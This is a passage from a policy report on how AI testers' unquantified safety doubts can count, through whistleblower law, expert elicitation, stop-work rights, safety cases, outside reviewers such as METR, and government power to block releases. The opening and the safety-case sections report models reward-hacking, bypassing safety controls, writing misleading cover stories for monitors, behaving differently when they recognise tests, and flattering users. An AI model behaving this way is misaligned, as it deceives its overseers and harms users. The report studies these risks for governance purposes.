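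The sources gave technical reasons for their doubts. They said that more capable models get better at earning training rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safety controls, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These concerns are much more specific than "it felt off", and the companies could test at least some of them.

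Both companies answered that safety work could slow their releases. Anthropic also said its responsibility "starts in training" and pointed to the recent delay in pretraining. Neither company disputed that employees were worried. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* noted that the Axios report contained no response from executives to the specific fear that they would put profit first.

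Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about half a percent of its staff, and some were outside the two companies. The claim about "many" employees rests on what the sources said about their colleagues, and people with serious doubts probably spend more time with others who share them. Readers also can't tell which sources had used the models themselves, which had heard about the tests from others, or how accurate their earlier warnings had been.

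Anthropic's alignment lead had publicly expressed the same worry as the anonymous sources, writing in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was agreeing with an essay by his chief executive, which was much less risky than contradicting a launch plan.

Politicians responded quickly to the Axios report. According to IBTimes UK, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. If Congress called the employees to testify, they would have to give up the anonymity that had let them speak.

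### What whistleblower law protects

California's legislature first tried to protect employees who object with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Saunders supported the bill partly because it would have covered employees who warned of critical harm from a model even if nobody had broken a law and no harm had yet occurred. SB 53, which the governor signed a year later, includes a narrower version of this protection.

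As enacted, SB 53's new protections apply to frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protections would normally cover someone who tests whether a model can help build weapons, but might not cover a colleague who judges the model's tone. They exclude evaluators who are not employees.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime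 without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

This wording doesn't require a measurement. An expert who has watched a model evade its controls in several conversations could have reasonable cause without knowing how often it happens. The employee also only has to believe that there is a danger, not that harm is more likely than not, so a warning with a one-in-ten chance of being right might qualify. But a complaint that "this model feels wrong" would probably fail because it doesn't name a specific danger. A tester who writes down the behaviour, the feared harm and the conversations that prompted the concern would have a much stronger case.

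The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some of the hazards that depend most on judgement. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update would have struggled to use this provision, even if they had predicted the harm correctly, because flattery that worsens users' mental health one person at a time does not cause a single incident with more than 50 victims. They could still have had protection if they had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law.

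SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It does not protect leaks to journalists, so sources could not rely on it when they spoke to Axios. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, so it is better suited to an early doubt. In a court case over retaliation, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

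The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current employees, and it can protect people who report reasonable suspicions without proof. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public. But the suspicion must concern a breach of the law rather than a danger that the law permits. A tester could argue that releasing a powerful model despite a serious unexamined hazard breaches the developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That argument would be harder if the company had examined the hazard and disagreed with the tester.

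US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if no other law had been broken. It would protect people who give unquantified warnings better than the European rule does, though the danger would still have to be specific.

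A ban on retaliation is most useful against dismissal or a lost promotion, but the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed worried more often about being labelled negatively or damaging relationships. A court can't make colleagues include someone socially, and an employee would struggle to prove that being left out of a meeting was a punishment. An anonymous channel avoids some of these problems, but it prevents an executive from considering the tester's record. That record matters when the concern is an unquantified judgement, whereas a failed test is equally convincing whoever reports it.

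## Procedures and laws that make a judgement count

Whistleblower law can protect a tester who raises a doubt, but it doesn't require anyone to act on it. Hazardous industries have developed procedures that give such doubts more weight, and legislators have begun to regulate how AI developers handle risk. Few of these procedures and laws let a tester, auditor or official stop a release solely because they judge it unsafe.

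### From a feeling to a range

Structured elicitation collects experts' opinions as numbers without letting the loudest or most senior person set the answer. Each expert first makes a private estimate, usually a best guess with a low and a high value. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

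When a tester says that a model "feels wrong", the facilitator has to find an event that somebody could later check. Suppose the tester remembers conversations in which the model praised users for stopping their medication. The facilitator might then ask, "If we release this version, will a review of 10,000 conversations from the first month find more than 20 in which the model encourages someone to abandon treatment?" The table shows invented answers from four testers, each giving a low, best and high probability.

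| Tester | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 10%, 20% | 10%, 15%, 30% |
| B | 10%, 30%, 60% | 15%, 30%, 50% |
| C | 2%, 5%, 10% | 5%, 15%, 30% |
| D | 20%, 40%, 70% | 20%, 35%, 60% |
| Average | 9%, 21%, 40% | 12.5%, 24%, 42.5% |

Tester C, who had used the model only for coding, raised their estimate after reading the other testers' conversations. Tester D lowered theirs slightly after learning that the previous model had sometimes done the same thing.

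The executive now has a best estimate of 24% that the fault will appear, but still needs the probability of serious harm. If the team thinks one in three models with this fault would cause serious harm, the best estimate of that probability is 8%, with a range from about 4% to 14%. In the earlier invented example, a delay was worthwhile above 6.25%, so it is worthwhile at the best estimate but not at the low one. People can now argue about whether "one in three" is right instead of whether the tester is too nervous.

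The conversion loses a lot of information. The tester may have been reacting to the model's whole manner, but the question covers only one possible consequence of it. If the model's real fault is that it draws users away from their friends, the 24% doesn't measure that. The average also hides the gap between testers who said 15% and one who said 35%, perhaps because they had seen different conversations. And it looks as reliable as a measured score, though it isn't, so the facilitator should send the executive the testers' reasons and the conversations along with it.

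A tester who can't name a specific behaviour needs a broader question, such as "Will we have to withdraw this version within 60 days for a reason that no current evaluation covers?" OpenAI's testers could have estimated that probability in April 2025 without having identified sycophancy as the problem.

A simple average treats every tester as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall in the intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

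Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each interval and pᵢ is the share that should have. The analyst then looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table applies this to three invented experts.

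| Expert | True answers in each interval, out of 20 | Calibration score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 79% |
| Second | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Third | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | Almost 0% |

The third expert's ranges missed the truth half the time, although they should have missed it one time in ten. The full method multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ones. The weights above assume that the three experts gave equally narrow ranges.

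Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 past studies and found that such weights usually did better than equal ones, even on questions not used to set the weights. Suitable test questions for AI testers are hard to find. A company could ask them to predict how often earlier models misbehaved in the ways that Williams and colleagues tracked. Their answers would show who judges common faults well, but a company can't write 20 test questions about catastrophes that have never happened.

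### The right to stop the work

In many hazardous industries, any worker may halt a job that looks dangerous. US rules for offshore oil and gas require operators to let everyone on a facility stop work, without fear of reprisal, when a condition could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm. Anyone told to stop must do so at once. The person with ultimate authority on the facility then decides whether work can resume.

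The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the work is unsafe, not a measurement, to stop it. Managers keep the final decision, but the work stays stopped while they make it, so delay doesn't help those who want to continue. By contrast, a product head who can wait for the launch date has much less reason to look into a tester's doubt.

An AI developer could let any qualified tester hold a release for a week. Suppose, in the earlier invented example, that a one-week hold costs $5 million and that investigators have a 30% chance of confirming a real hazard during the hold. If they confirm it, the company takes the full delay, which costs $50 million and prevents $800 million of harm, a net benefit of $750 million. Ignoring false confirmations, the hold is worthwhile when the probability of serious harm is above 5 / (0.3 × 750), or about 2.2%. The second tester's warning implied a probability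 of 3.9%, which is too low to justify the full delay but high enough to justify a week's hold.

Workers often don't use such rights. Ragain and colleagues reported in the trade magazine *Drilling Contractor* in 2011 that employees intervened in only about two of every five unsafe acts they saw. Speaking to a colleague counts as intervening, so halting a whole job is presumably rarer. Weber and colleagues (2018) studied what helps and hinders workers in stopping a job. Their title, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done," describes one obstacle.

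AI testers may be even more reluctant than rig workers to call a stop. A rig worker can usually see the danger and could be hurt by it, while a tester would be stopping a launch the whole company is waiting for, to protect strangers from something that may not happen. A company could make it easier to call a stop by keeping the tester's name from the launch team. It could also expect a few holds every year and ask why if there were none.

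None of the six companies' safety frameworks compared earlier describes such a right for an individual tester. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative signals block a launch comes closest, but doesn't specify who may invoke it.

### Making the launch side argue for safety

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It added that the explanation could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

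According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI usually argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A reviewer can reject any of these arguments without a measurement that contradicts it. If a tester has seen a model behave differently when it seems to recognise a test, low scores no longer show that the model lacks an ability. The tester doesn't have to show that the model has the ability, just as Frances Kelsey only had to find Merrell's studies incomplete.

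Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is built this way, and most of its claims about misalignment are worded judgements. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is unknown to the company. Four narrower claims support this one. Such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, and also given an assessment of the current ones. It is "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, and also given a review of how Anthropic actually trained the models.

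How well four such claims support "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the first leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and a misaligned model would pass each of the other three checks half as often as a sound one. If the checks are independent, the chance falls to 3%. If all three share one blind spot, they count as a single check and the chance is 11%. The report's limitations include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which could be such a blind spot. A reviewer who suspected this could reasonably refuse to accept "very unlikely", even without a number of their own.

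Safety cases also invite confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that its preparation had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

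One remedy is to have other people write the case against. Anthropic has used an internal team of critics for this, and its August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review can catch gaps in the reasoning, but it should not count as an independent opinion, because Claude belongs to the model family whose safety is in question.

The AI Futures Project doubts that safety cases are the right basis for slowing AI down at present. Lifland disagrees with Amodei's idea of blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could measure computing power without having to judge whether a safety case is convincing. But a limit on computing power slows every developer equally, including one whose model is safe.

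### What outside reviewers can see and do

A launch team can pick a sympathetic internal reviewer, and employees who criticise a safety case have to consider their careers. Both problems are smaller with an outside reviewer. By early November 2026, METR's *Updates* listed five reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. The table shows what METR had access to.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw |
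|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk, pilot report | Internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk, Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Five passages redacted from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
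| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |

The pilot entry comes from METR (2025), and the May entry comes from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

These reviews have affected what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original Opus 4.6 sabotage report and of a revised version that it expected Anthropic to publish. It did the same in May for the section on automated research.

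The terms of publication have varied more than the access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The company did neither, and METR made minor changes in response to its comments but kept the same conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers may soften a finding they expect the company to block.

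For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

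Two careful people could read METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled and disagree about whether Anthropic's threshold had been met. The threshold is a doubling due to AI alone, and METR thought only that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 70% of the extra speed and the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.7 times its earlier level, which is below the threshold. If the pace had tripled, the top of METR's range, AI alone would have raised it to 2.4 times, which is above the threshold.

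Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means the public has to trust METR's assessment of Anthropic's judgement.

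METR could not delay a release under the published terms of any of these reviews. Embedded evaluators have more access but no more power over a launch. Amodei wants them to check safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that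 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR weaker terms. It has set up three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrowly defined reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information than one in the lowest and can publish without approval.

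Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, outside the restricted categories, employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. This may be the most useful provision for a tester who has a doubt but no measurement to support it. The tester can mention the doubt to somebody who understands the technical details, doesn't report to the launch team and can ask other staff whether they have noticed the same thing. METR had wanted developers to guarantee private interviews with staff, which would help people who don't want a manager to know about the conversation.

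Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish. Its criticism will delay a release only if executives, customers or politicians react to it. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement, although its own conditions for a good evaluator include financial and operational independence from the company.

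OpenAI pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. METR lists a three-week project at OpenAI, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. The test was useful, but it did not establish an ongoing presence for outside evaluators at the company.

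### Whether an official could block a release

The table compares laws, a voluntary agreement and proposals by who could stop a release under each, and on what grounds.

| Instrument | Who could stop a release | Could judgement be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Yes, though not by a routine check before release |
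| EU Code of Practice | The developer, if it finds the risk unacceptable | Yes, but the judgement is the developer's |
| California's SB 53 | No official; the state can seek fines | No |
| White House accord | The companies themselves | Only if they choose |
| Amodei's November 2026 principles | The US government | Yes, after a defined administrative process |

The EU has the strongest existing rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model, demand that the developer reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and fine a developer that refuses. The quoted phrase leaves room for expert judgement, though "substantiated" suggests that an official would need reasons and examples. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, so the official would usually be acting against a model that people already use.

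The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Signatories decide beforehand how much risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also have to make particular people responsible for overseeing, managing and checking risk. A tester at such a company can find out who is responsible for a risk and ask why that person accepts it, but still has no vote on whether to proceed.

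SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company's framework promises a "holistic judgment" and an expert thinks the judgement was wrong, the state would have to prove that the company broke its promise, not just that it made a mistake. Even then, a single fine would be at most 2% of the $50 million that a delay cost in the invented example.

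The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Enforcing that ban would have depended on a court's judgement of what was unreasonable. The governor signed the act after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, SB 53, which has no such ban. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups the two laws with an Illinois bill, SB 315, as transparency measures.

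In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor who thought a model unsafe could tell the board, but the accord would not legally require the board to stop the release.

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can get a model withdrawn. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable under pressure from the Trump administration. Mowshowitz explains in *AI #173* that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Officials telephoned Amodei, and when he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, they complained that he wasn't taking the jailbreak seriously enough. According to Mowshowitz, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to fix a piece of code, and the model then found security weaknesses that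 less restricted models could find as easily.

If that account is right, officials got a model withdrawn over a hazard that its developer had good reason to think was no greater than that of models already on the market. The newsletter Interconnects raised the concern that future releases could be "judged on vibes by an executive branch with minimal technical talent". The case shows why it matters whose unquantified judgement a law would empower. An official who has never used the earlier models lacks the experience that can make a tester's intuition worth trusting.

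Anthropic had called for a formal power of this kind earlier that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that the government should have the legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, with penalties tied to global annual revenue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. According to The Decoder, the rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would therefore exempt most of the small companies that David Sacks later said they would cover.

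A rule can require developers to submit to testing without letting the tester block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate a model before release. The centre could not block the model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. The FDA's 60-day rule had the same weakness when Kelsey reviewed thalidomide.

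In November, Amodei extended the proposed power to internal deployment and training. The government could block either if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined process that avoided "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replied that disputed judgement calls seem unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

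These positions are closer than they look, because a process can require an official to give written reasons, hear the developer's answer and allow an appeal without requiring a number. Such a process would have improved on the telephone call about Fable. It is harder to decide how convincing the official's reasons must be, and a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress drew criticism on this point. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the draft seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model, while overriding parts of state law. If officials had to prove that a model would cause a catastrophe, they would be in the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

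Amodei wants a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors. A fixed wait avoids this problem because nobody has to prove anything to get it. Lifland's group estimates that such a wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

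Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Liability could make executives take a tester's written warning more seriously, since a lawyer could later use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger, as lawyers used Margaret Gould Stewart's emails against Meta. But it could also lead executives to discourage staff from writing down their doubts.

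Some legislators want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would end the argument about how much risk to accept, but somebody would still have to judge which models are too powerful for humans to control.

A bill giving the federal government power to block releases is unlikely to become law before 2029. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House after the midterm elections. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which 80,000 Hours considers achievable. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even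 if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, may already have that much support.
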